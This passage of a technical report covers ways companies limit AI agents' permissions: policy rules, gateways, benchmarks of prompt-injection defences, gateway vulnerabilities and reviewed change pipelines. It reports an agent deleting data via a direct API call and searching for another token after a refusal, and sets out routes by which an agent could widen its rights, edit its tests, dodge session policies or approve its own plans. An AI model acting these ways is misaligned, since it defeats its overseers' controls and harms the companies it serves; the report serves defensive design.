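*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a stricter relationship between *A* and *U*. Every agent must lack at least one permission that its user has, and the system refuses to register an agent that does not. In a prototype with invented company data, the full design, which also requires separate approval for risky actions, blocked all five attacks tried. Ordinary role-based control blocked four, but five attacks are too few to show much. The company may also reduce the user's permissions after registration, so the system should recompute the intersection at every call.

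### Rules by role, attribute, tool and parameter

A company can limit an agent's actions at different levels of detail. A role such as "clean-up agent" might include the right to manage fields, but this right covers every field in Salesforce. An attribute rule can add conditions, for example that an administrator made the request and that nobody has edited the field for a year. Both the role and the attribute rule can stay in place for months.

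A tool list names the operations the agent may call. For the Legacy Tier request, it could include searching the configuration, deleting fields and changing field permissions, but leave out creating users. That would stop the attack in the web comment. It would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong field, because the same tool deletes them all. A parameter rule also checks the values in the call. A policy for this request might read:

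```
default: refuse
expires: 2 hours after the request

allow search_configuration
  when text = "Legacy Tier"

allow delete_field
  when record_type = "Customer"
  and field = "Legacy Tier"

allow set_field_access
  when team = "Sales Operations"
  and field = "Discount Limit"
  and access = "edit"
```

The policy refuses anything it does not explicitly allow, so it blocks the general right to customise Salesforce without having to mention it. It limits the agent to what was requested but does not check whether the request was wise, so the agent may delete the Legacy Tier field even if the nightly billing export still uses it.

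Parameter rules work only if the important choice appears in a parameter. The PocketOS agent sent its request to Railway's general API address, with the delete command inside a longer piece of text. A rule that checked only the address would have allowed the request. A tool that runs any command on a computer has the same problem.

A narrow tool can also include a safety step. The company could replace `delete_field` with `retire_field`, which first searches for references to the field and stops if it finds any. The agent could not skip this search, although the search would still miss references in programs outside Salesforce.

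### Salesforce's three levels of control

Salesforce's *Best Practices* describes limits at the client, the server and the platform. The client controls which users can connect to which MCP servers, and some clients also restrict tools by role. The server determines which tools are available, and the platform checks the user's permissions whenever a tool runs. In the formula's terms, the platform enforces *U*, the choice of server narrows *S*, and the client can provide a rough version of *A*. None of the three derives *T* from the administrator's request.

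The simplest way to limit an agent is to choose which of Salesforce's four record servers it connects to. An agent that answers questions about customers needs only `sobject-reads`, and one that corrects phone numbers can use `sobject-mutations`, which cannot delete. The union rule applies here too, so connecting one agent to both `sobject-mutations` and `sobject-deletes` largely defeats the purpose of separating them.

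In Salesforce's ordinary API, assigning a permission set to a user means creating a record. An administrator should therefore test whether `sobject-mutations` accepts records of that type before assuming that it can't change access rights.

Setting finer limits takes more work. A company can build a tool on a Named Query, which fixes the objects and fields the tool returns. It can also write a tool in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, and add its own conditions. An Apex tool for changing the discount limits, for example, might accept only a team name from a short list and always change the same field.

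Salesforce also labels some tools as read-only and others as destructive, so a client can run read-only tools automatically and ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. But Salesforce calls these labels "hints, not enforcement", because some clients ignore them. It also advises companies not to use one level of control to make up for gaps in another. This advice is hard to follow when the user is an administrator, because the company then has to rely on the server and the client for tighter limits.

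### Keeping the agent from widening its own rights

The policy for the Legacy Tier request is useless if the agent can edit it. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent add a line allowing `create_user` and then create the account. Kodathala keeps the policy in a database for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot read or change it. A settings file on the laptop where the agent runs gives much weaker protection.

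But a policy may need to change during a task, because the agent often discovers what it needs as it works. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model propose changes to the policy while a separate program checks them. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
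3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name, which narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing email, this is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, distinguishes expansions from narrowings by checking whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. In their tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted prompt injections, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

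An agent that edits permissions needs a further limit, because Progent's solver compares Progent's own policies and does not examine permissions in Salesforce. If the policy allows `set_field_access` for any team, the agent could call it for a team that includes its own account. The agent would gain a right in Salesforce without any change to the Progent policy, so the solver would not detect it.

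The company therefore has to limit both which permissions the agent can grant and who can receive them. It should block changes to the agent's account and to every role and group that includes it. If the agent acts as the administrator, the block has to cover her account too, because the agent also gets any right she gains.

The agent could also gain rights indirectly by creating a second account and signing in with it, resetting another administrator's password, or editing an automation that runs with higher permissions. Amazon's cloud has a partial remedy, the permissions boundary, which caps an account's rights whatever other policies someone attaches to it. A company can require every account an administrator creates to carry the same cap. In Salesforce, the simplest solution for the Legacy Tier request would be to let the agent change sales operations' access to the discount-limit field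 and send every other permission change to a person.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

An agent that is permitted to edit both discount limits and approval routes could raise a limit and then remove the approval step that would have caught the larger discounts. Either change might be routine by itself, so a rule that checks one call at a time would allow both.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads from a database and later sends an email outside the company. A company may want to allow both actions, but together they may amount to a data leak. They propose rules that take account of what the agent has already done. Each rule is a function

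π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, not the set of allowed actions in the earlier formula. *P* is the path of steps so far, and *s*\* is the action the agent proposes next. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and always returns 0 or 1.

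The paper sets out several rules. One blocks a high-risk agent from any external action unless the path already contains a human approval. Another calculates a score when an agent sends data outside the company, dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level. An agent that had read level 3 data on a four-level scale would score 0.75. A third rule depends on the shared record. If an agent at a bank has seen confidential deal data, the rule can block it from passing a task to an agent on the trading side.

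A policy engine combines the scores before each step. If the rules return π₁, π₂ and so on, the combined score is

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

With scores of 0.75 and 0.2, *v* is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Depending on the company's thresholds, the engine then allows the action, pauses for a correction or an approval, or ends the task. The paper's stated aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations under a fixed limit, because an engine that blocked everything would prevent all violations but get no work done.

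The probabilities are the weakest part of the proposal. The formula gives the chance that at least one rule is broken only if the rules are statistically independent. If the same sensitive file triggers two rules, the formula counts it twice. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough labelled data to calibrate the scores. Their reference implementation, from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, treats the scores as measures of severity. The paper reports no experiments.

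A simpler version looks usable now. The engine can keep a few facts about each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has touched, how many steps it has taken and whether a person has approved anything. Most rules can then return a yes or no answer. In the discount example, a rule could block the agent from removing an approval step after raising a related limit, and from raising the limit after removing the step.

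Someone still has to anticipate the dangerous combination, and the engine has to observe every step. If the agent writes and runs a script that makes 50 changes, the engine may record only one step. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan their way around the rules, which they call reasonable for current agents but fragile. They warn that an agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a task that conflicts with the rules could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

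### How well enforced limits work in tests

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks on two test sets, from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. They say the agents remained about as useful as before.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent tells the user. The paper also objects that Progent depends on correct policies, and that malicious text in a tool's results may lead Progent to loosen them. The approval step for loosening a policy answers the last objection, unless the company sets it to approve everything automatically.

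CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The software that runs the plan tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules before each tool call. In the Legacy Tier request, the stranger's comment could corrupt a value, but it could not add a step that creates an account, because the planning model never receives the comment.

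This protection makes some ordinary tasks difficult. In Progent's example, the user's instructions are in Alice's email, so a model that cannot read the email cannot plan the work.

Two of the systems published in 2026 are designed to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a trained classifier for most decisions and refers about 3 per cent of tool calls to a language model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the agent reference numbers in place of sensitive data. It also ties each approval to the exact request, so changing the recipient of an email after approval invalidates the approval.

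| System | Who tested it, and on what | Attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | *Agent-Sentry*, its own benchmark | 97.7% blocked | 69.2% |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry*, a second benchmark | 99.3% blocked | 31.0% |
| Agent-Sentry | *Agent-Sentry*, the second benchmark | 94.3% blocked | 95.1% |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid, AgentDojo | 0.64% succeeded, against 31.48% without it | 60.82%, against 70.10% without it |

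The table's figures for Progent and CaMeL come from a competitor, and the results depend on the tasks and on who writes the policies. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents another rival system, found no successful attacks against Progent in live tests. While under attack, agents using Progent completed 59.7 per cent of the banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of the office tasks, slightly more than agents using the *Bounded Agents* system.

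CaMeL's low completion rate is consistent with the results of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which compared two policies for handling untrusted text on AgentDojo. With no attack present, agents completed 33.2 per cent of tasks under a policy that refused any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted content, and 62.5 per cent under one that checked where the values in each call came from. The stricter policy could block the Legacy Tier deletion simply because the administrator's agent had opened a customer record containing a web comment.

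That comparison used GPT-4o, and the SecureClaw tests used the smaller GPT-4o mini, so neither shows how agents built on current models would behave. *Bounded Agents* partly avoids this problem by simulating a model that an attacker fully controls. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test inserts the attacker's call directly. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded, or about 3 per cent.

Kodathala tested 15 models that were current in July 2026 on eight attack scenarios. Without outside controls, individual models refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With his gateway in place, no attack succeeded. In a separate banking test, the gateway stopped all seven calls the attackers wanted but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. These results come from a preprint whose sole author tested his own system. He notes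 that checking the user's identity does not stop an injected instruction that acts with that user's authority. If the user is an administrator, only the rules on tools and parameters are left to block such an instruction.

Those rules can have gaps that a benchmark score does not show. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls and tests them with versions of the open models Gemma and Llama. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from more than 44 per cent to zero with both models. Yet some injected instructions still redirected payments to recipients the user already knew, and in nine of the office cases with Llama, the agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered. The benchmark did not count either as a successful attack. A company testing an administrative agent should therefore compare the target system before and after each run and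 look for every change that nobody requested.

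## Gateways between the agent and the software

The rules on tools and parameters have to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change or skip them. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* compares the options. Instructions to the language model are the weakest, because a prompt injection or the model's own mistake can override them. Checks inside each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit once a company has many tools. The post favors a gateway, which puts the checks in one place outside both the agent and the tools. AWS has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells a gateway, but the reasoning applies to other companies' gateways too.

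### One deletion through a gateway

Suppose the company in the Legacy Tier example puts a gateway in front of its Salesforce tools and gives it the policy written for that request. The policy allows a search, the deletion of one named field and one change to sales operations' access. The deletion might then go as follows:

1. The agent's client connects with a token that the company's authorization server issued for the gateway. The gateway checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time. It also reads the administrator's name and, if the token has an `act` claim, the agent's.
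2. The client asks which tools are available. The gateway gets the list from the Salesforce server, removes every tool that the policy would always refuse, and returns the remaining three. The model never receives a description of `create_user`.
3. The model produces a call to `delete_field`, with "Customer" as the record type and "Legacy Tier" as the field. The gateway checks that the call has the parameters the tool expects, in the right format.
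4. The gateway compares the caller, the tool and the parameter values with the policy. They match the rule for Legacy Tier, and the policy has not expired, so the gateway allows the call.
5. The gateway attaches a short-lived Salesforce token for the administrator, who authorised this connection earlier. The agent never holds the token.
6. The gateway forwards the call. Salesforce checks the administrator's permissions as usual and deletes the field.
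7. Salesforce's reply passes back through the gateway, which removes anything the agent should not receive, such as a password or a customer's home address.
8. The gateway records the call, the decision and the result.

Someone who steals the client's token can only send calls through the gateway, which still applies the policy. Snowflake points out that an agent cannot leak a Salesforce credential it never had, and argues that a shorter tool list makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool.

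Filtering the reply protects data but cannot reverse an action. By the time the gateway inspects Salesforce's answer, Legacy Tier is gone.

### Deciding and enforcing

A policy decision point determines whether the policy allows a call, and a policy enforcement point forwards or stops the call accordingly. The two can be parts of one program or separate services, and several gateways can share one decision point so that they all apply the same rules.

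In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, the policy engine is the decision point and AgentCore Gateway is the enforcement point. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting, useful for testing, in which the engine decides on every call but the gateway does not enforce its decisions. If a company forgets to change the setting after testing, its logs could show refusals for calls that the gateway let through.

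A decision point also needs a way to resolve conflicts between policies. AgentCore blocks a call unless a policy permits it, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions, regardless of the order of the policies. An administrator therefore can't accidentally cancel an existing prohibition by adding a permission.

### Three gateway designs

AgentCore's policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies easier for software to analyse. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Somebody then edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. A person skimming the edit could easily mistake the extra condition for a restriction, but an order for 73 limited-edition items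 would now get a discount that the old rule refused. Cedar's analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

An administrator can also describe a policy in plain language and have a model translate it into Cedar. The analysis then checks for contradictions and for rules that allow or refuse everything. It cannot detect that a valid rule names the wrong field, so someone who understands the request still has to read the translated policy.

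According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, AgentCore removes a tool from the agent's list only if the policy would refuse every possible call to it. The agent would therefore still see `delete_field`, even though it is allowed to delete only the Legacy Tier field, and the policy engine would check the field name when the agent called the tool.

Customers can add their own code, called interceptors, to run before the policy decision and after the tool replies. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the first interceptor runs before Cedar to add information for the policy to use.

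The open-source agentgateway, a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, uses rules written in Common Expression Language (CEL). According to its documentation, the rules apply to individual MCP operations, such as listing or calling tools, and the gateway hides tools a client may not use. Learn Cloud Native (2026) placed the gateway in front of a test server with a large catalogue of tools. The client found only the one permitted tool and called it successfully. The test demonstrated the filtering but did not include an attack.

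As of May 2026, agentgateway listed a tool's parameters as unavailable to these authorization rules, so a rule could allow or block `delete_field` but could not limit it to the Legacy Tier field. A company using that version would need a narrower tool, such as one that can delete only Legacy Tier.

Agentgateway can handle Enterprise-Managed Authorization for clients that do not support it. Posta, Pathan and Kobler explain in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that the gateway exchanges the tokens while the client uses the company's normal sign-on. A company therefore doesn't have to wait for every agent maker to add the feature. But in the example configuration, the gateway needs login secrets for both the identity provider and the software vendor's authorization server.

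*The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*, from the identity provider Okta, describes an Agent Gateway that verifies the agent, controls which tools it can use, holds the credentials and logs each call. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity* adds that the list of tools depends on the person the agent is acting for. Agent Gateway uses the same identity-assertion exchange as Enterprise-Managed Authorization for systems that support it, and manages the user's OAuth consent for others, such as GitHub and Slack.

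Okta intends Agent Gateway to work on top of a company's existing gateway, which would continue to route traffic and limit request rates. In July, Okta was offering Agent Gateway only as a research release, so customers had little experience with it.

| Gateway | Who runs it | Rules | What a rule can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Gateway | AWS | Cedar | Token claims, tool and parameters |
| agentgateway | Whoever installs it | CEL | Token claims, server and tool, but not parameters as of May 2026 |
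| Okta Agent Gateway | Okta, with a version for a company's own infrastructure | Okta access policies | Agent, user and tool |

All three can make revocation faster, because a gateway can refuse a dismissed administrator's next call even if her Salesforce token has not expired.

### Salesforce's case against custom proxies

Salesforce advises customers to use its hosted MCP server rather than build a custom proxy that passes requests to its ordinary APIs. It argues that such a proxy bypasses the platform's security controls, removes the record of individual requests and needs more maintenance as the APIs grow.

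The claim about security controls is too broad, because a proxy still needs a Salesforce token and Salesforce still checks the permissions of the account behind it. The objection is convincing, however, against a custom proxy that logs in with a shared service account, which hides who asked for a deletion. The hosted server requires a named user.

The case for a gateway is that Salesforce's access controls apply only within Salesforce. As Snowflake notes, agents chain calls across systems, with each call depending on the result of the last. An agent might read a customer's contract terms in Salesforce and then post them in a Slack channel that outsiders can read. Salesforce could properly allow the first action and Slack the second, because neither would have the information needed to detect a leak. Okta (2026) presents Agent Gateway as a single endpoint for agents from any vendor, which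 would at least apply the same rules to both calls.

A company can have both kinds of control by putting its gateway in front of Salesforce's hosted server. The gateway checks the deletion against the company's policy, and Salesforce then checks the administrator's permissions. Salesforce's argument doesn't apply here, because the calls still reach the hosted server under a named user's identity.

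### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS claims enforcement only for tool traffic that goes through the gateway. A gateway in front of Railway's MCP server would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent the request directly to Railway's API. Okta points out that the tokens developers paste into an agent's configuration do not expire, so they still work after the company installs a gateway.

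The company therefore has to close the direct route at the target system. It can revoke the old tokens and, where the system allows it, accept API calls only from the gateway. In Salesforce, administrators could register the gateway as the only client of the hosted MCP servers. An agent that controls the administrator's browser could still delete Legacy Tier on the ordinary website, through the same screens she uses, without making a tool call.

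Some traffic also passes through a gateway without a policy check. AgentCore applies its policies only to MCP tools, and AWS says the gateway always allows a server's prompts (reusable instructions) and resources (data). A document with a planted instruction could therefore reach the model as a resource, regardless of the policy on tools.

### Calls the gateway cannot interpret

An AgentCore policy can use information about the caller and the call's input parameters, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. It has no access to the current state of Salesforce. The policy can check that the agent is asking to delete Legacy Tier, but not whether the nightly billing export still uses it. It can also check that a permission change applies to sales operations, but not whether that team includes the agent's own account.

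An interceptor could look up the team's members and add the result to the call for the policy to check. It would have to replace any value the agent supplied, or the agent could claim that the team was safe. Even then, someone could add the agent to the team just after the lookup.

The design of the tools affects how much the gateway can check. Salesforce warns against tools so small that they work only in a fixed order, because an agent won't know the order. It also warns against tools that combine too many steps, such as creating a sales lead, scoring it and assigning it to a salesperson. It recommends putting a multi-step process with its own decisions into a Flow, a Salesforce automation that the agent can start. But a gateway may receive only the call that starts the Flow, regardless of what the Flow then changes. A company that permits this call also permits every step in the Flow,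 including any added later.

Some gateways only authenticate callers and control access to whole servers. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a post by the security vendor Linx Security, argues that this is too coarse for servers that offer both harmless and dangerous tools. For example, the Salesforce server Headless 360 can both query records and manage users. With a single rule for the whole server, a company would have to allow both or block both.

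AgentCore supports temporal policies, which take earlier calls in a session into account. Such a policy might stop a harmful sequence, such as an agent raising a discount limit and then removing the approval step. But AWS requires the caller to supply the identifier that groups calls into a session. If the agent could choose a new identifier between the two changes, it could presumably evade the policy, because the first change would belong to a different session. The company should have the client software generate the identifier and keep it where the model can't change it.

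### Wrong refusals

A gateway that refuses calls by default will sometimes block legitimate work. In an example from AWS, one policy allows gold customers to process refunds below $100, and another forbids gold and platinum customers from processing refunds below $500. Because prohibitions override permissions, gold customers can't process any refunds. Cedar's analysis can find this conflict before the policies take effect, though it can't identify policies that are consistent but too strict for the company's needs.

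When AgentCore refuses a call, the agent receives an error message saying that the policy does not allow it. The agent may then report the problem or try another method. At PocketOS, an agent that lacked permission searched for a different token. A wrong refusal can therefore create a security risk as well as a delay, particularly if the agent can find other credentials.

AWS lets customers test a policy on real traffic before enforcing it. In log-only mode, the policy engine evaluates each call and counts the calls where the new policy would have changed the decision. AWS says that if the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows that AWS advises customers in its console to test this way to avoid unintended refusals.

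The method works better for frequent calls than for administrative ones. A company may delete a field only a few times a year, so a two-week trial could easily include no deletions, and a count of zero would then be no evidence about the deletion policy.

### What VeriWeave Govern's tests measured

VeriWeave Govern is a decision point for agents that can send a call to a person as well as allow or refuse it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, define its decision *D* on a proposed action *x* as follows:

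- *D*(*x*) = deny if any matching rule prohibits the action.
- Otherwise, *D*(*x*) = review if a matching rule requires a person, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches.
- In all other cases, *D*(*x*) = allow.

A rule can require particular types of evidence. For the Legacy Tier deletion, the company might require an approved change ticket, and ten old emails about the loyalty scheme could not replace it, however relevant they looked. VeriWeave also checks whether a document is current, properly signed and from an authoritative source.

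The main test used 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including health care, financial services and software engineering. VeriWeave's mean accuracy was 0.9888, and it never allowed a case labeled "review" or "deny". A role-based system scored 0.5864 and an attribute-based system 0.4947.

The labels came from a program that used the same approach to evidence and review as VeriWeave. The high score shows that VeriWeave applied its designers' rules correctly, even when the test included outdated documents and forged signatures. The test also helped to identify which parts mattered. Without the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.73 per cent of the cases. But this kind of test can't show that the rules suit a real company. The comparison with the other two systems is also weak, because neither could represent the evidence requirements. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge both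 limits.

A smaller test is more informative about wrong refusals. Two people independently labelled 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, without seeing VeriWeave's decisions. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 for review and denying 50. VeriWeave again made no false allows, but it sent 30 of the 80 allowable cases to review. The paper reports a false-review rate of 20 per cent because it divides by all 150 cases. The rate among allowable cases is 37.5 per cent, which is more relevant to people making legitimate requests.

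Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA), another widely used policy engine, also sent 30 allowable cases to review. The researchers had written equivalent policies for both engines, so the errors probably came from the policies, not the software. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the human decisions more closely. It sent only one allowable case to review and wrongly allowed none, although it sent to review three cases that the people had denied.

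That result is not a good reason to let a language model control the gateway. The model's answers may vary, and an attacker may be able to manipulate them. The test also included only 70 cases that should have been reviewed or denied. Even if these had been a random sample of real requests, a system with no false allows in 70 cases could still have a true error rate of about 4 per cent.

### Many credentials in one place

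A gateway that attaches credentials must store them or be able to obtain them, so an attacker who controls the gateway may gain access to every system behind it. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had several serious security failures in 2026. It mainly connects applications to language models, but it can also forward MCP tool calls.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a failure in the first check a gateway makes, which is authenticating the caller. The LiteLLM gateway had a fallback for servers using OAuth. When LiteLLM could not validate a caller's key, the fallback could replace the failed result with an empty identity and let the request continue. An attacker with an invented token could then list and call the gateway's MCP tools and reach the services connected to them, which made the gateway a confused deputy.

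INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as published on 8 July, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Version 1.84.0 of LiteLLM fixes it. The US agency CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). NHI Mgmt Group also says the MCP authentication flaw has been exploited.

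Many owners had left their gateways open regardless of this flaw. Corgea reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

In October, the security company Check Point disclosed two more LiteLLM flaws, which earlier releases had fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that one came from a missing permission check, which let anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway change its configuration and potentially take it over. The other flaw could expose the keys that the gateway stored for AI providers.

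On 21 October, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole cloud logins, API keys and other secrets from computers that installed it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for less than two hours. The security company Socket says LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week. After an earlier attack in March, another security company, Hudson Rock, linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains.

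LiteLLM believes the October attacker entered the company's internal gateway, which was open to the internet, and found GitHub tokens in the logs. The coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's token in a response, and a gateway that logged full responses would save the token. The attacker then used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete records of it. A rule requiring two people's approval gave no protection once one attacker controlled both accounts. LiteLLM was still investigating and had not confirmed how the attacker first got in.

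These failures suggest keeping a gateway off the public internet where possible and removing secrets before it writes its logs. A company could also run a separate gateway for administrative tools, so that a break-in at the gateway staff use to search documents would not give an attacker permission to delete fields. Tokens scattered across laptops are still not a better choice, since they are harder to find and replace.

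### Outages and delay

If a shared gateway fails, every agent that depends on it loses access. The company also has to decide whether the enforcement point should refuse or allow every call when the decision point does not respond. Refusing calls stops work, while allowing them removes the protection. Refusing is usually better for administrative actions because work such as deleting an old field can wait until the gateway is working again. The company may still want an emergency credential for urgent repairs. People should keep it where the agents can't reach it, or the agents could use it to bypass the gateway.

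A failure mid-call is harder to handle. If Salesforce deletes Legacy Tier but the gateway fails before returning the reply, the agent can't tell from the call whether the deletion happened. Repeating the deletion would probably do no harm, but repeating a call that creates an account could create a second account. MCP tools can carry a label indicating that repetition is safe, although Salesforce treats this label, like its other tool labels, as a hint. The agent should check the system's current state before trying again.

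Typical delays look small in VeriWeave's tests. With four requests running at once, a decision took 10.42 milliseconds on average, and 95 per cent finished within 17.14 milliseconds. In a larger test of 40,040 requests, with 32 running at once, 95 per cent finished within 108.84 milliseconds and none failed.

These figures come from the system's designers and depend on their hardware. They cover making and recording the policy decision, but not the credential exchange or the call to the target system. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also recorded averages of 1.89 milliseconds for OPA, 8.56 milliseconds for Cedar and 1.34 seconds for Gemma, but the setups were too different for a fair comparison. At 10 milliseconds per decision, a task with 50 tool calls would take about half a second longer, while using Gemma to check every call would add more than a minute.

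## Making changes through reviewed configuration

A gateway has to allow or block each call as it arrives, usually without access to the current state of Salesforce. A change pipeline allows more time for the decision, because the agent only proposes a change and a separate process applies it later.

### From proposal to change

A change pipeline keeps the configuration in text files under version control, which stores every version of the files and who changed them. A proposal usually goes through these steps:

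1. The agent reads the current configuration of the live system with a read-only credential.
2. It edits a separate copy of the files so that they describe the configuration it wants.
3. A tool compares the edited files with the live system and lists what it would have to create, change and delete.
4. The pipeline makes the same changes in a sandbox, a copy of the system for testing, and runs tests there.
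5. A reviewer reads the list of differences and accepts or rejects it.
6. A separate process, with its own credential, applies exactly the differences the reviewer accepted.

In step 5, the reviewer should rely on the list from step 3 rather than on the agent's description of its change. The agent may have misunderstood the change, or a prompt injection may have made the description misleading. An injection can also corrupt the proposal, but the agent still cannot apply it.

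Pipelines often read their rules from a file in the same repository, including which tests to run and whose approval to require. An agent that can edit this file can propose a change that removes the review. If it can edit the tests, it can delete any test its change fails. The company should keep these files where the agent can't write to them, or at least require a different approver for changes to them.

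### Terraform's plan and apply

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and changes cloud infrastructure from text files. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes much the same sequence. The command `terraform plan` works out how the infrastructure differs from the files and can save the planned changes in a plan file. A person reviews the plan, and `terraform apply` carries it out. HashiCorp advises teams to skip the review only for non-critical infrastructure.

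The plan ends with a count of changes, such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy" in one of HashiCorp's examples. If someone asked only for a new server, a "destroy" count above zero is a reason to stop.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats receiving a saved plan file as approval and runs the plan without asking for confirmation, even if it deletes things. Terraform does not check that anyone has read the plan, so the surrounding pipeline has to control who can start the apply step and with which file. An agent that could start this step with a file of its choice could in effect approve its own plans.

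The planning step can use a read-only credential, but Terraform can't verify that it belongs to the same account as the credential used to apply the changes. A badly configured pipeline could plan against a test account and apply the result to the live one.

The plan file can expose secrets because it contains the full configuration, the recorded state and any variables, which may include passwords. HashiCorp also warns that if the pipeline passes secrets to Terraform when it plans a proposed change, anyone who can submit a change can discover them. That includes the agent, so the planning step should receive only secrets that the agent is allowed to know.

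### Tying the approval to one plan

Suppose a reviewer approves proposal 212, in which an agent proposes deleting the Legacy Tier field. Before the apply step runs, the agent revises the proposal to also delete the Region field. If the pipeline has recorded only that someone approved proposal 212, it may delete both fields.

The pipeline prevents this with a hash. When the tool produces the plan file *P*, the pipeline computes *h* = SHA-256(*P*) and stores *h* with the reviewer's approval. Just before applying a plan, the pipeline hashes that plan's file and stops if the result differs from *h*. Adding the Region deletion would change the file and therefore the hash.

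Hashing the configuration files instead would not be enough, because the differences also depend on the live system. Suppose the files contain a complete list of customer fields, and the agent has removed the Legacy Tier field. The reviewer sees one deletion. A colleague then adds a Region field directly in the live system. The files and their hash are unchanged, but applying them would now delete both fields.

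The hash of the plan has a different weakness. An approved plan may still delete only Legacy Tier, but somebody may have built a new approval rule on that field since the reviewer looked. The approval should therefore also record the state *S* from which the tool computed the plan. The apply process then runs the plan only if two conditions hold:

SHA-256(*P* now) = SHA-256(*P* approved)

version(*S* now) = version(*S* at planning)

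Terraform has a built-in form of the second check. According to a post on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform gives each snapshot of its recorded state a lineage, which identifies the series the snapshot belongs to, and a serial, a whole number that rises with each new snapshot. The plan file stores both values, and Terraform rejects the plan unless they match those of the latest snapshot.

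But the serial counts only Terraform's own snapshots. Editing a server's settings in the cloud provider's console does not create a snapshot, so a saved plan can pass the check after the live system has changed. A stricter pipeline would compute a new plan just before applying and continue only if the new plan listed the same changes as the approved one.

Some teams compute one plan for the reviewer and a new one after the reviewer has accepted the files. HashiCorp describes the first plan as a throwaway that nobody will apply. If the live system changes in between, the second plan can include unreviewed changes, so the pipeline should stop whenever the two plans differ.

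### Salesforce deployments and ServiceNow approvals

Salesforce can export much of its configuration as metadata files and deploy edited versions of them. A check-only deployment tests whether the changes would succeed, without making them, and returns an ID. Salesforce's *deployRecentValidation()* describes how a company can later use this ID to deploy the same components without repeating the tests. The check must have succeeded for the same target within the last 10 days, and its tests must have run at least 75 per cent of the relevant code.

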